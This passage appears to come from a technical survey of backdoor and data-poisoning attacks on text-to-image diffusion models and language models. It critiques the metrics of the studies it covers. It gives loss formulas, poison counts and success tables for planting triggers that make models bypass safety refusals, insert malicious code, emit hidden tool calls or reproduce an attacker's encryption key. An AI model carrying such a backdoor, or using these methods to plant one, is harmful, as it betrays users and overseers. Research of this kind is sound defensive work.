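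The patch can't be pure white. When Chen and colleagues set γ to 0 inside it, a grey square appeared in the corner of the outputs. On CIFAR-10, the share of triggered images that resembled real 8s fell from 75% to 40%, while the result for horses hardly changed. They argue that fixed pixels give the model no randomness to turn into varied outputs. The formula for x̂_0 suggests a simpler reason, which is that setting γ to 0 multiplies the network's output by zero and so removes its influence on those pixels. Their x̂_0 value is about 0.003 at the first step and stays there, which is roughly mid-grey on the scale from −1 to 1. A grey corner stands out against the black background of a digit but hardly matters in a photo of a horse. The Mickey Mouse attack also got worse even though it needs no variety, which fits the second explanation better.

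### What TrojDiff's success rates mean

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned existing models for 100,000 steps and evaluated 10,000 triggered images per attack. They trained a classifier on the relevant dataset for horses and for faces, and used a digit classifier for the 8s. They also ran each classifier on real test images of the target class. Each pair of figures below gives the result for the standard sampler, then for DDIM with 100 steps.

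| Model and target | Real images accepted | ASR, Hello Kitty trigger | ASR, white patch trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, horses | 90.0% | 90.1% / 87.3% | 79.3% / 81.5% |
| CelebA, chosen type of face | 89.6% | 96.9% / 95.4% | 92.4% / 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, handwritten 8s | 99.4% | 99.3% / 97.6% | 99.8% / 98.7% |
| CelebA, handwritten 8s | 99.6% | 99.2% / 98.3% | 99.7% / 99.4% |

For the class outside the training data, seven of the eight rates are above 98% and the other is 97.6%. The paper's introduction says the rate is always above 98%, which is true of the averages. The models had never produced a digit before the attack, so a backdoor can add a new kind of output as well as select one the model could already produce. Clean quality barely changed, with average FIDs within 0.6 of those for a model that had the same fine-tuning without the backdoor.

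The classifier recognises only 90% of real horse photos, so a rate of 90.1% is about as high as this test can be expected to go. An 8 is also much easier to recognise than a horse in a 32-by-32 picture. The results therefore don't show that horses are a harder target than digits. On CelebA, the triggered faces scored higher than real ones. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the outputs are closer to the training images than real test photos are. Another possibility is that the model draws typical faces and leaves out the borderline cases that confuse the classifier, which labels only 80% of CelebA test photos correctly.

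A second measure, attack precision, is the share of triggered images that fall within the region of feature space that real examples of the class occupy. For 8s from the CIFAR-10 model, switching from the standard sampler to DDIM lowered the average ASR by only 1.4 percentage points, but attack precision fell from 75% to 65%. Evidently, many of the DDIM images were recognisable as 8s but did not look much like real ones.

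Neither measure captures variety, so a model that generated the same perfect horse every time would score 100% on both. Chen and colleagues measured diversity only for images generated without the trigger, so their results don't show whether the backdoor reproduces the whole class or only part of it.

With Mickey Mouse as the target, TrojDiff's MSE was between 0.00001 and 0.0006, a nearly exact copy. Lin and colleagues got a much higher MSE of 0.07 when they ran TrojDiff with a cat as the target in their benchmark, BackdoorDM. The MSE stayed at 0.07 as they raised the poison rate from 10% to 90%. This looks more like a mismatch in the set-up than a failure to learn, but the benchmark doesn't show which it is.

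### A description planted in the text encoder

In a text-to-image model, the attacker can define the set of acceptable outputs by writing a prompt. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, did this by altering only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. One of their backdoors made the model draw the singer Rick Astley instead of a boat on a lake when one Latin o in the prompt was replaced with a Cyrillic o, which looks the same but has a different character code.

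They start with two copies of the encoder. The teacher E stays frozen, and the student Ẽ learns the backdoor. Write v⊕t for a prompt v with the trigger inserted and y_t for the attacker's text. The backdoor loss is

L_backdoor = average over v of d(E(y_t), Ẽ(v⊕t))

where d measures how far apart two embeddings (the encoder's output vectors) are. Struppek and colleagues use the negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when the two point in the same direction. Minimising this loss gives the triggered prompt the embedding that the clean encoder would give the attacker's prompt. A second loss keeps the student close to the teacher on ordinary prompts w:

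L_utility = average over w of d(E(w), Ẽ(w))

The total loss is L_utility + β·L_backdoor, with β = 0.1. Training requires English captions but no images, and planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on one graphics card. The denoiser needs no change because it can already generate images of whatever the new embedding describes.

The attack has two forms, which differ in y_t. In a target prompt attack, y_t is one fixed text, such as "A photo of Rick Astley dancing", which the model follows instead of the user's prompt. In a target attribute attack, y_t is the user's own prompt with the word containing the trigger replaced by the attacker's attribute. If the attribute is "black and white photo", the user still gets the scene they described, but without colour. In the attribute attack, the model therefore learns a rule for changing prompts, so its possible outputs are as varied as the prompts.

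Struppek and colleagues think that a success rate describes such behaviour poorly, so they measured similarity instead. When the target was a prompt, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the triggered input and the target rose from 0.22 to 0.89. They also compared the triggered images with the target prompt using CLIP, a pair of encoders that places images and texts in a common space. The score was 30.8, against 30.3 for a clean model given target prompts directly. The clean score averages over 35 target prompts and the backdoored one over five, so the small difference is not meaningful, but the backdoor works about as well as typing the target prompt.

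Parts of the user's original scene sometimes survived the attack, and in some cases more than one letter had to change before they disappeared. Attribute attacks sometimes failed on subjects with a very distinctive look, such as celebrities. Struppek and colleagues also planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger character. This weakened the target prompt attacks somewhat but left the attribute attacks about as strong as before.

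The utility loss was essential. With it, the backdoored encoder gave an FID of 17.54, close to the clean encoder's 17.05. Without it, the FID rose to 155, and the encoder's accuracy on a standard image-classification test fell from 70% to 2%. Giving the backdoor loss a hundred times its usual weight did similar damage.

The backdoor also affects other systems that use the same encoder. When Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search engine, the triggers made it return pictures close to the target prompts. They also used the method for safety, with words associated with nudity as the triggers and an empty text as the target. This suppressed explicit images for those words, though phrases such as "taking a shower" could still produce them.

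### Changing the denoiser instead

An attacker can also alter the denoiser, which reads the text encoder's output, and leave the encoder unchanged. BadT2I, from *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023), fine-tunes the denoiser to put a fixed patch in the generated image, replace one object with another, or add a style.

In the notation of Lin and colleagues, the attack trains the backdoored model M̂ to minimise

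‖M̂(triggered prompt, ε) − M(target prompt, ε)‖²

where M is the frozen clean model, and a term of equal weight keeps M̂ close to M on ordinary prompts. For a style, the target prompt is the user's prompt with the style added. For an object, it is the prompt with "cat" in place of "dog". For a patch, the attack pastes the patch onto the target image. The teacher-student idea is the same as in Rickrolling the Artist, but the comparison comes later in the pipeline, after the denoiser has used the text. That makes it slow, because every training step has to run a large image network.

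EvilEdit avoids training altogether. Each cross-attention layer multiplies the prompt's vectors by two matrices, called the key and value weights, to put them in a form that the image features can use. EvilEdit changes these matrices so that the trigger gives the same result as the target used to. *REDEditing* (2025), a paper on a related attack, summarises the objective. With W_0 for an original matrix, W for its replacement, and c and c' for the vectors of the trigger and the target, the attacker minimises

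‖W·c − W_0·c'‖² + ‖W − W_0‖²

The second term keeps the change small. Because the expression is quadratic in W, calculus gives the answer directly. For a single pair of vectors it is

W = W_0 + W_0·(c' − c)·cᵀ / (1 + ‖c‖²)

Multiplying this by the trigger vector c gives a point that is a fraction ‖c‖²/(1+‖c‖²) of the way from W_0·c to W_0·c'. When c is long, the fraction is nearly 1, so the trigger's output is almost the same as the target's. For any other vector v, the output shifts in the same direction, in proportion to the overlap cᵀv. Words unrelated to the trigger therefore keep their original outputs, while the outputs of words with similar vectors move slightly towards the target.

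### Five kinds of target on one benchmark

BackdoorDM lets researchers compare these attacks on the same model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, by type of target (fixed image, patch, added object, replaced object or added style). TrojDiff's horse and digit targets don't fit neatly into any of the five types, because a model without prompts has no original object to replace.

Besides the ASR, Lin and colleagues measure the preservation success rate, which is how much of the rest of the prompt still appears in the picture. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, lists the things a prompt mentions apart from the target, checks the picture for each one, and reports the share it finds. For example, if a backdoor turns dogs into cats and the prompt describes three dogs on a beach, GPT-4o checks whether the picture still shows a beach.

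They tested replacing dogs with cats most widely. Their comparison includes two attacks based on personalisation, a technique for teaching a model a new word from a few pictures. Textual inversion learns a vector for the new word and changes nothing else, while DreamBooth retrains the model's weights. To use either technique as an attack, the attacker supplies pictures that don't match the word.

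| Attack | ASR, GPT-4o | ASR, image classifier | Rest of prompt preserved | Clean FID | Time to plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, target prompt | 96.8% | 95.4% | 5.5% | 19.3 | 5 minutes |
| Textual inversion | 88.7% | 76.3% | 30.3% | 18.4 | 39 minutes |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 37.1% | 85.3% | 17.7 | 17 seconds |
| DreamBooth | 51.3% | 43.3% | 60.2% | 38.3 | 44 minutes |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 24.8% | 82.2% | 18.0 | 3.9 hours |

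The attacks that most reliably produce a cat also tend to lose the rest of the scene. Rickrolling is a target prompt attack, which is supposed to discard the user's prompt, so its 5.5% is not a failure, although Lin and colleagues count it against the attack. It does mean that the attack in the top row of the table solves an easier problem than replacing one animal and keeping everything else.

The image classifier probably makes the gap look larger than it is, because it gives each picture a single label and many captions describe several things. Even without a trigger, it labelled only about half of the pictures generated from dog prompts as dogs. A cat alone in the frame is easier to label than a cat on a busy street, so the classifier's scores favour attacks that remove the rest of the scene. GPT-4o, which was asked directly whether each picture contains a cat, gave every attack a higher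 score than the classifier did, with the largest increase for EvilEdit.

Styles and patches gave better results. With "black and white photo" as the target, Rickrolling's attribute attack had an ASR of 96.3% and preserved 66% of the other content, while BadT2I had an ASR of 91.3% and preserved 91%. BadT2I also placed its patch in 99.6% of triggered images while preserving 90% of the content. Lin and colleagues suggest that a target is easier to plant when it doesn't conflict with the prompt. A picture can show a dog and be black and white, but a backdoor that swaps the dog for a cat has to override the user's word. BadT2I's results for patches (99.6%), styles (91.3%) and objects (40.3%) fit this explanation well, but the three rates are only loosely comparable because GPT-4o answers a different question for each type.

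BiBadDiff is the only attack in the benchmark that relies purely on data poisoning. It adds mislabelled images to the training data and leaves the training procedure unchanged. Its patch appeared in 34% of triggered images, and the clean FID rose to 105. Lin and colleagues think it did poorly because their prompts were more complicated than the short captions in the original experiments, which had the form "A photo of a [class name]". This is a single attack, but it suggests that results for attackers who control training are weak evidence about attackers who can only add data.

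The text-trigger version of VillanDiffusion copied a fixed target image most accurately, with an MSE of 0.001. It took 29 hours and had a clean FID of 28.8. To add objects, Lin and colleagues adapted EvilEdit to turn a dog into three dogs and BadT2I to add a zebra next to the dog, but they show only example pictures. When they repeated the text-to-image attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.0, most were less successful.

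### A meaning as the trigger

In all of these attacks the trigger is a particular character, word or pattern. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SemBD, an attack triggered by the meaning of a prompt, so many different sentences activate the same backdoor. That meaning is a combination of subject, action, object and scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden.

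Like EvilEdit, SemBD edits the key and value matrices, but it finds the new values by gradual optimisation. It takes eleven paraphrases of the trigger sentence, with encoded forms c_i, and a target prompt with encoded form c', and minimises

Σ_i ( a_k·‖W_k·c_i − W_k⁰·c'‖² + a_v·‖W_v·c_i − W_v⁰·c'‖² )

W_k and W_v are the key and value matrices being edited, the superscript 0 marks the clean versions, and a_k and a_v are weights. Paraphrases have similar encoded forms, and multiplying similar inputs by the same matrix gives similar results, so the backdoor should extend to wordings the attacker never used. Chen and colleagues tested this with 100 new paraphrases written by GPT-5 and report an ASR of 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and an average of 99.8% on the larger SDXL.

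The same property also lets sentences similar to the trigger activate the backdoor. Without a countermeasure, incomplete versions of the trigger sentence activated it 78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on SDXL. Chen and colleagues therefore add a loss that trains the model to respond to fragments of the trigger sentence as the clean model does. At their recommended setting, this reduces false activations to 3% and 6%, respectively.

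Those low rates are for fragments of the kind used in the training. Whole sentences with one element missing did worse:

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object missing | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene missing | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Related meaning | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An ordinary user could easily write one of these near misses. It is hard to set an exact boundary for a backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning, and the more paraphrases it covers, the more innocent prompts are likely to set it off.

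The paper also shows how much success rates depend on the test. It reports an ASR of 100% for EvilEdit on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while BackdoorDM reports 61% or 37%, depending on the judge. For BadT2I, it reports 54%, while BackdoorDM reports 40% or 25%. Only Rickrolling scores about the same in both, at 95% to 98%. The two papers used different prompts and targets, so none of these numbers is necessarily wrong.

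### Damage to prompts without a trigger

Most of these papers report that the backdoor barely harms output quality on clean inputs. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) tested this claim on ordinary prompts close in meaning to the target, where damage seemed most likely. They planted a Rickrolling attribute backdoor that turned pictures black and white when the trigger "6" was present. When they asked for a black and white photo of a cat, without the trigger, the model produced a colour picture.

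To measure the effect, they wrote 120 prompts that combined 20 subjects with six phrases such as "grayscale photo", and 120 control prompts with neutral words such as "portrait photo". No prompt contained the trigger. For each prompt x they computed the drift between the clean encoder and the backdoored one:

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_backdoored(x))

The drift is 0 when the two embeddings point the same way. On average, it was 9.4 times as large for the black and white prompts as for the controls. The ratio was 3.2 for a backdoor whose target was a blurry style and 1.5 for one whose target was a dog.

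The backdoor also made some pictures match their prompts less closely. Chen and Zhu measured the match with a clean copy of CLIP. For the black and white prompts, some scores fell by as much as 0.10, about a third of the usual value, while the controls' scores hardly changed. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Chen and Zhu explain the damage with a local approximation. Let x_0 be the target, δ a small change in meaning, and Δf the difference between the backdoored and clean embeddings. Then

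Δf(x_0 + δ) ≈ Δf(x_0) + J·δ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of Δf at the target. Training pulls triggered prompts towards the target's embedding and tries to keep clean embeddings in place. The target itself moves little, so the term J·δ dominates and nearby prompts shift by different amounts. The measured shifts were concentrated in a few directions, which would explain why some prompts suffered badly and others barely changed.

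The evidence is weaker for objects. With the dog as the target, the change in CLIP scores did not differ significantly between related and unrelated prompts (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu's numbers don't support their description of severe failures among the worst-affected dog prompts. At the worst 5%, the score fell by 0.026 for related prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and at the worst 1% the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. A textual inversion backdoor, which leaves the rest of the encoder frozen, caused almost no damage even with the black and white style.

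Style backdoors in the encoder leave clean quality unharmed on the average prompt, but not on prompts near the target. The usual tests miss this because such prompts are rare in general caption sets. If one caption in 200 asks for a black and white picture and each of these loses 0.10, the average score falls by only 0.0005. FID is even less suited to finding the problem because it doesn't use the prompts, so a good colour photo of a cat counts as good even when the user asked for black and white. Rickrolling's utility loss probably also misses the problem, because it averages over captions that seldom mention the target.

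FID can also miss changes to individual pictures. BackdoorDM gave the clean and backdoored models the same ordinary prompts and starting noise, then used LPIPS, a score where 0 means no difference, to measure how different the resulting pictures looked. Textual inversion scored 0.006, so its FID of 18.4 is probably close to the clean model's. EvilEdit had a better FID, 17.7, but its LPIPS was 0.18, and BadT2I's LPIPS was 0.21. These two attacks changed many ordinary pictures without making them look worse as a group. A different picture may be just as good, so LPIPS alone doesn't show damage.

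Chen and Zhu did not test attacks on the denoiser. Such tests would be useful because EvilEdit's formula moves every word whose vector overlaps with the trigger's. They would need to include prompts close in meaning to the trigger, as well as those close to the target.

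## Text as the target, from set phrases to exact strings

Text targets differ mainly in how much of the output has to be exact. Some backdoors only have to cause a behaviour, such as refusing every request or answering at great length, and almost any wording will do. Others have to make the output mention a topic or express an attitude, such as a preference for one brand or contempt for whatever the user asks about. A code pattern or a set phrase is stricter, because particular words must appear in an answer that can otherwise vary. The strictest target is a string that must match exactly, such as an encryption key, because one wrong character can make the output useless.

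Exact text is easier to score than an image because a program can check whether a phrase or a key appears in the output, without a judge or a threshold. For behaviours and attitudes, researchers need a judge or an indirect measure.

### Gibberish and very long answers

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents can backdoor language models of very different sizes. The main target output was gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary.

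The researchers measured success by perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N)·Σ log p(token_i) )

N is the number of tokens, and p(token_i) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, while a perplexity of 50 means its predictions were as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among 50 tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary texts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the perplexity rose by over 200 for every model size, although those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

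Gibberish is among the simplest targets an attacker could choose. Any run of random tokens counts as a success, so the model has no specific string to memorise. It only has to learn to ignore the context after the trigger and spread probability across the whole vocabulary. According to Anthropic, gibberish is also practical for research because researchers can measure it directly in a model fresh from pretraining, while a target such as vulnerable code usually requires further training to measure reliably.

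A second experiment in the study used a slightly more demanding target. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Any German continuation counted as a success. Success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model saw and hardly at all on their share of the data. The study leaves open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned samples, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found backdoored code and bypassed safety training harder to achieve than gibberish.

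*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) suggests that a more specific target can be much harder to plant. It tested backdoors in models acting as agents that carry out tasks by typing shell commands. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, roughly thirty times the share that was enough to produce gibberish in a model of about the same size. After three further stages of training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the target at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of tasks, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so on 2.1%. The later training can't fully explain these low rates, because the smallest model scored only 0.4% right after pretraining.

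Other behaviours need very little poisoned data. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, made models write summaries several times longer than the user asked for. The summaries were still accurate, but the harm was financial, since providers charge for each token a model generates. The researchers fine-tuned four open models, from 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, on examples that asked for either a terse or a verbose summary. In 2% of the terse examples, they put "seriously" or "Tell me seriously" in front of the request and paired the request with the verbose summary.

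They report the result as an inflation rate, the average length of the triggered summaries divided by the average length of the same model's terse ones. The trigger made summaries of civil-rights lawsuits 6.2 to 7.3 times as long and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. In models without the backdoor, the same phrases changed the length by less than 7%. The difference between the two datasets roughly follows the training data, where the long summaries were about five times as long as the short ones for lawsuits and three times as long for news. Summary quality remained high. In the smallest model, triggered lawsuit summaries scored 4.36 out of 5 for consistency with the source, compared with 4.34 for summaries that the user had asked to be long.

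The lawsuit dataset has 1,129 suitable training cases, so 2% is only about 23 poisoned examples. The attack probably needs so few because half of the clean data already teaches the model to write long summaries on request, so the poisoned examples only have to link one more phrase to that skill.

In another version, Li and colleagues used a request for brevity as the trigger, poisoning "Briefly summarize the above text" but not "Tersely summarize the above text". Other words for "briefly" also activated the backdoor, so honest users could easily set it off. Some of these words also made a clean model's summaries longer, but by much less.

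### Four kinds of target in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks, called mask tokens, and fills them in over several steps in any order. During training, a random share ρ of the response's tokens turns into masks, and the loss measures how well the model guesses the hidden ones. Zhai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *BadDLM*, backdoored two such models, LLaDA and Dream, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the same method for four kinds of target:

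- a concept: recommending Nike to people who are shopping
- an attitude: answering in a toxic and negative tone
- a safety bypass: complying with requests the model would normally refuse, which leaves the content of the output to whoever writes the prompt
- a code payload: inserting a malicious snippet into otherwise working code

The attacker first marks the tokens in each poisoned response that carry the target, such as the word "Nike" or the inserted snippet. Zhai and colleagues began with a loss that gives extra weight to training examples in which many of the marked tokens are masked. They then proved that this is equivalent to leaving the loss alone and masking the marked tokens more often. All other tokens keep the ordinary masking rate ρ, while the marked ones get

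ρ_λ = ρ·e^λ / (1 − ρ + ρ·e^λ)

The number λ sets the strength of the attack, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. The main experiments used λ = 1.8, so when half of the ordinary tokens are masked, about 86% of the marked tokens are masked.

Zhai and colleagues argue that ordinary masking spreads the training signal too thinly for the model to learn a rare link between trigger and target. Heavier masking may also work because it hides the whole target more often. If some of the target's tokens are visible, the model can predict the rest from them without using the trigger. It has to produce the target from the trigger and the surrounding text only when all of the target's tokens are hidden. For a five-token target, the chance of this is 3% at a masking rate of 50% and 47% at a rate of 86%.

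They fine-tuned the models on 4,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, with the word "sudo" as the trigger. The table gives the attack success rates, with λ = 1.8 unless it shows another value:

| Model and training | Concept | Attitude | Safety bypass | Code payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, ordinary fine-tuning | 38.5% | 42.4% | 48.4% | 52.4% |
| LLaDA, BadDLM with λ = 0.5 | 40.4% | 40.8% | 28.4% | 76.9% |
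| LLaDA, BadDLM with λ = 1.0 | 53.6% | 66.8% | 56.7% | 86.5% |
| LLaDA, BadDLM | 91.2% | 94.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% |
| Dream, ordinary fine-tuning | 45.1% | 48.9% | 52.4% | 53.8% |
| Dream, BadDLM | 94.1% | 93.2% | 91.3% | 90.5% |

At full strength, the kind of target makes little difference. All eight scores lie between 90% and 95%, and the code payload has the highest score on LLaDA but the lowest on Dream. Ordinary ability also barely changed. LLaDA's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by at most 0.2 points, from 65.5 to 65.3.

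The targets differ more in the weaker settings, where the code payload was clearly the easiest. It is a more exact target than a negative attitude, so exactness alone does not make a target hard. The code payload was probably easier because an inserted snippet looks much the same in every poisoned example, while a negative attitude is worded differently each time. The four columns are not fully comparable, because a program searched the outputs for the brand name and the snippet, while GPT-5 judged the other two targets. The name search also counts innocent mentions of Nike, which is why the unmodified models scored 2.7% and 5.8% on that target.

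The safety bypass rate fell from 48% with ordinary fine-tuning to 28% at λ = 0.5. This is unexpected because λ = 0 is ordinary training, so a small λ should score at least about as well. Either the ordinary fine-tuning differed in some other way or results vary a lot from run to run, so small differences in the table mean little.

Zhai and colleagues also backdoored a version of LLaDA that had not been instruction-trained, so that a trigger made it write in the style of the King James Bible. When 50 of the 1,000 training passages were poisoned, 85% to 87% of the triggered outputs were in that style.

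### Set phrases and commands

When the target is a fixed sentence, every poisoned example can contain the same words. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested how its length matters. Their attack, ShadowMask, applies BadDiffusion's idea of a second noising process to text. In ordinary training, each token survives to step t with probability a_t and otherwise becomes a mask. In a poisoned example, the text is the attacker's target, and a token that doesn't survive becomes either a mask or the trigger:

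- unchanged: probability a_t
- trigger: probability (1 − a_t)·q
- mask: probability (1 − a_t)·(1 − q)

The attacker sets q, the share of corrupted tokens that are triggers. The model learns to turn both masks and triggers back into the target, so a trigger in later input steers the output toward that target.

Cao and colleagues trained a small, 139-million-parameter model from scratch with targets of 1, 5, 26 and 36 tokens, poisoning 1% of the data. ShadowMask succeeded at least 95% of the time at every length. Plain data poisoning, which adds the trigger to the input and the target to the output but leaves the masking unchanged, succeeded 53% of the time with the 36-token target and only 1.6% with the one-token target. This fits the explanation that the training signal is too weak, since a one-token target is only one prediction among those for all the other tokens in the passage.

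The attack also worked on LLaDA, where a one-sentence request for the system prompt appeared in 100% of triggered answers. The share of ordinary answers that a judge rated as good fell from 85% to 82%. In a later test, *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used ShadowMask to plant eight sentences in each of four models. The targets ranged from a command to delete files to a false statement about the moon, and the attack succeeded at least 87% of the time for every one. A language model judged success, so these rates may include near matches as well as exact ones.

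The best training examples for planting a phrase depend on the phrase. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) compared a fixed refusal with a fixed shell command, choosing poisoned examples for both from the same pool. The ten examples most typical of the best sets for the refusal never appeared in the best sets for the command. Descriptive tasks, such as summarising, worked well for the refusal. A poison rate high enough for one phrase may therefore be too low for another of similar length.

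*SilentCall* (2026) gives the clearest count of how many poisoned examples it takes to implant a command. The target was a hidden tool call, an instruction that makes an agent's software take an action, in a model with 4 billion parameters. The 161 fine-tuning runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as a success if at least 90% of triggered inputs produced the call. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

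As in the gibberish study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. The threshold was at least three times as high, possibly because the target was more exact, but the studies differ too much to be sure. One poisoned models during pretraining and the other during fine-tuning, and they define success differently. The clean examples in SilentCall served to keep the backdoor from activating without the trigger. When there were at least as many of them as poisoned examples, 31 of the 36 successful models made the call on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts.

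### A key of random characters

A random string is much harder for a model to reproduce than a sentence, because the model can't use its knowledge of language to fill in what it hasn't memorized. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model write code containing an encryption key chosen by the attacker, who could then read anything the victim encrypted with that code. The team, from Google DeepMind and ServiceNow, used the 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano. (This Lin is not the Lin of BackdoorDM.)

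The experiment started with 1,000 coding questions and answers and replaced one fifth of them with copies of a single poisoned pair. The question in that pair, an ordinary-looking request for an encryption function, served as the trigger. The answer was a short program with a hardcoded random key of 16 to 10,000 characters. The attacker in this scenario controls only the data.

They fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each of the model's weight matrices W and trains a small addition to it:

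W + B·A

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is the rank. A higher rank means more trainable parameters and so more room to store the key. Lin and colleagues tried ranks from 4 to 64.

Training ran for up to 100 epochs, so the model could see the 200 copies of the key as many as 20,000 times. This repetition matters because, as Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, models need to see a sequence a good number of times before they can repeat it word for word. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) found the same for random strings, which the model only guesses at first and later memorises.

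To test the backdoor, Lin and colleagues gave the model the trigger and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The table shows how many characters of the key matched, with the perplexity of the whole answer in brackets:

| Key length | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 (1.28) | 16 (1.02) | 0 (538) | 16 (1.00) | 16 (1.00) |
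| 100 | 0 (9.52) | 32 (1.51) | 47 (1.03) | 100 (1.04) | 100 (1.04) |
| 1,000 | 0 (104) | 0 (146) | 36 (2.81) | 33 (2.83) | 59 (1.12) |
| 10,000 | 0 (1,140) | 0 (1,190) | 4 (347 million) | 10 (70 million) | 24 (53 million) |

The 100-character key came back whole at ranks 32 and 64. No model returned more than 59 characters of the 1,000-character key or 24 of the longest one. Prompts without the trigger never produced any part of a key, and in one published example even a slightly reworded version of the trigger gave an answer without it. (Further fine-tuning on clean data made the keys disappear.)

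The paper's text and its results disagree in several places. The results label the shortest key as 10 characters long, but the text gives its length as 16, which must be correct because 16 characters matched. The text puts the perplexity at rank 64 below 1.5 for both of the longer keys, but the results give 53 million for the 10,000-character key. Guessing evenly among all tokens would give a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, and no vocabulary has 53 million tokens, so if the figure is right, the model was confidently wrong about much of the key. The text also says that matches always rose with rank, with one exception at the shortest length, but for the 1,000-character key they fell from 36 to 33 between ranks 16 and 32. The largest discrepancy is in the introduction, which describes verbatim reproduction of responses of up to 10,000 characters, although none of the results support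 this.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the longer keys "can still be reproduced through probabilistic sampling", meaning that a model which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would sometimes produce the whole key. They base this on the low perplexities. The definition of perplexity makes it possible to check, because the probability of a whole text is

p = perplexity^(−N)

Repeated sampling is not a practical way to produce the longer keys, even in the best case, the 1,000-character key at rank 64, which has a perplexity of 1.12. At about two characters per token, that key is roughly 500 tokens long, so the probability of sampling it is 1.12^(−500), or about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. At a billion answers per second, it would take over a hundred million years to appear. The token count is an estimate, but even 300 tokens would give a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. At a perplexity of 3,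 which the paper also treats as low, the probability for 500 tokens is about 10⁻²³⁹.

Sampling may make even the 100-character key unreliable. If the answer, including the code around the key, is about 150 tokens long, a perplexity of 1.04 implies about a 0.3% chance that sampling reproduces all of it exactly. The model could reproduce the key alone more often, but the perfect scores depend on greedy decoding, and many users run models with some randomness.

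The rank-64 model had nevertheless learned nearly all of the 1,000-character key. A random string of 1,000 letters and digits contains about 5,950 bits of information, and a probability of 2 × 10⁻²⁵ means only about 82 bits were missing. That may have been enough for the attack to work, because this program passes only the first 16 characters of the key to the cipher. If the 59 matching characters were the first 59, the program would have encrypted everything with the attacker's key. The longer keys therefore test memory more than the attack itself.

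### Why one weak token ruins a long string

Perplexity is an average over all tokens, while exact reproduction depends on the worst-predicted token. If every token of the 1,000-character key had the average probability of 1/1.12, or 89%, greedy decoding would have returned the key perfectly, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain places. Similarly, on the 100-character key, the rank-16 model returned only 47 characters despite having a slightly lower perplexity than the two models that succeeded.

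Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, studied this effect in models with 8 billion parameters. Their task has the same form as a backdoor, since a unique question must bring back a stored string, though the paper is not about backdoors. They point out that greedy decoding is certain to pick the right token if its probability is above one half, which means a loss below ln 2, or about 0.69. Below one half, the model may pick another token and then continue from that error. In long random strings, they found that a few tokens stayed below one half even as the LoRA rank increased, and that one position accounted for 28% of the failures.

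They also measured how the drop in average loss, ΔL, depends on the rank r and the length ℓ of the string:

ΔL = C·r^α·ℓ^(−β) + b

C, α and β are positive constants and b is an offset, all fitted to the data. A higher rank helps and a longer string hurts, which broadly matches the key experiment.

Xu and colleagues then changed the training to ignore every token whose loss was already below 0.69. On strings of random tokens, this raised the share of correct tokens in one model from 40% to 100% at rank 128. So the 100 characters that Lin and colleagues reached are not a fixed limit on what LoRA can store. Because this method changes the loss, however, only an attacker who controls the training could use it, and such an attacker could also choose a larger model or a higher rank.

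### Exact text copied from the prompt

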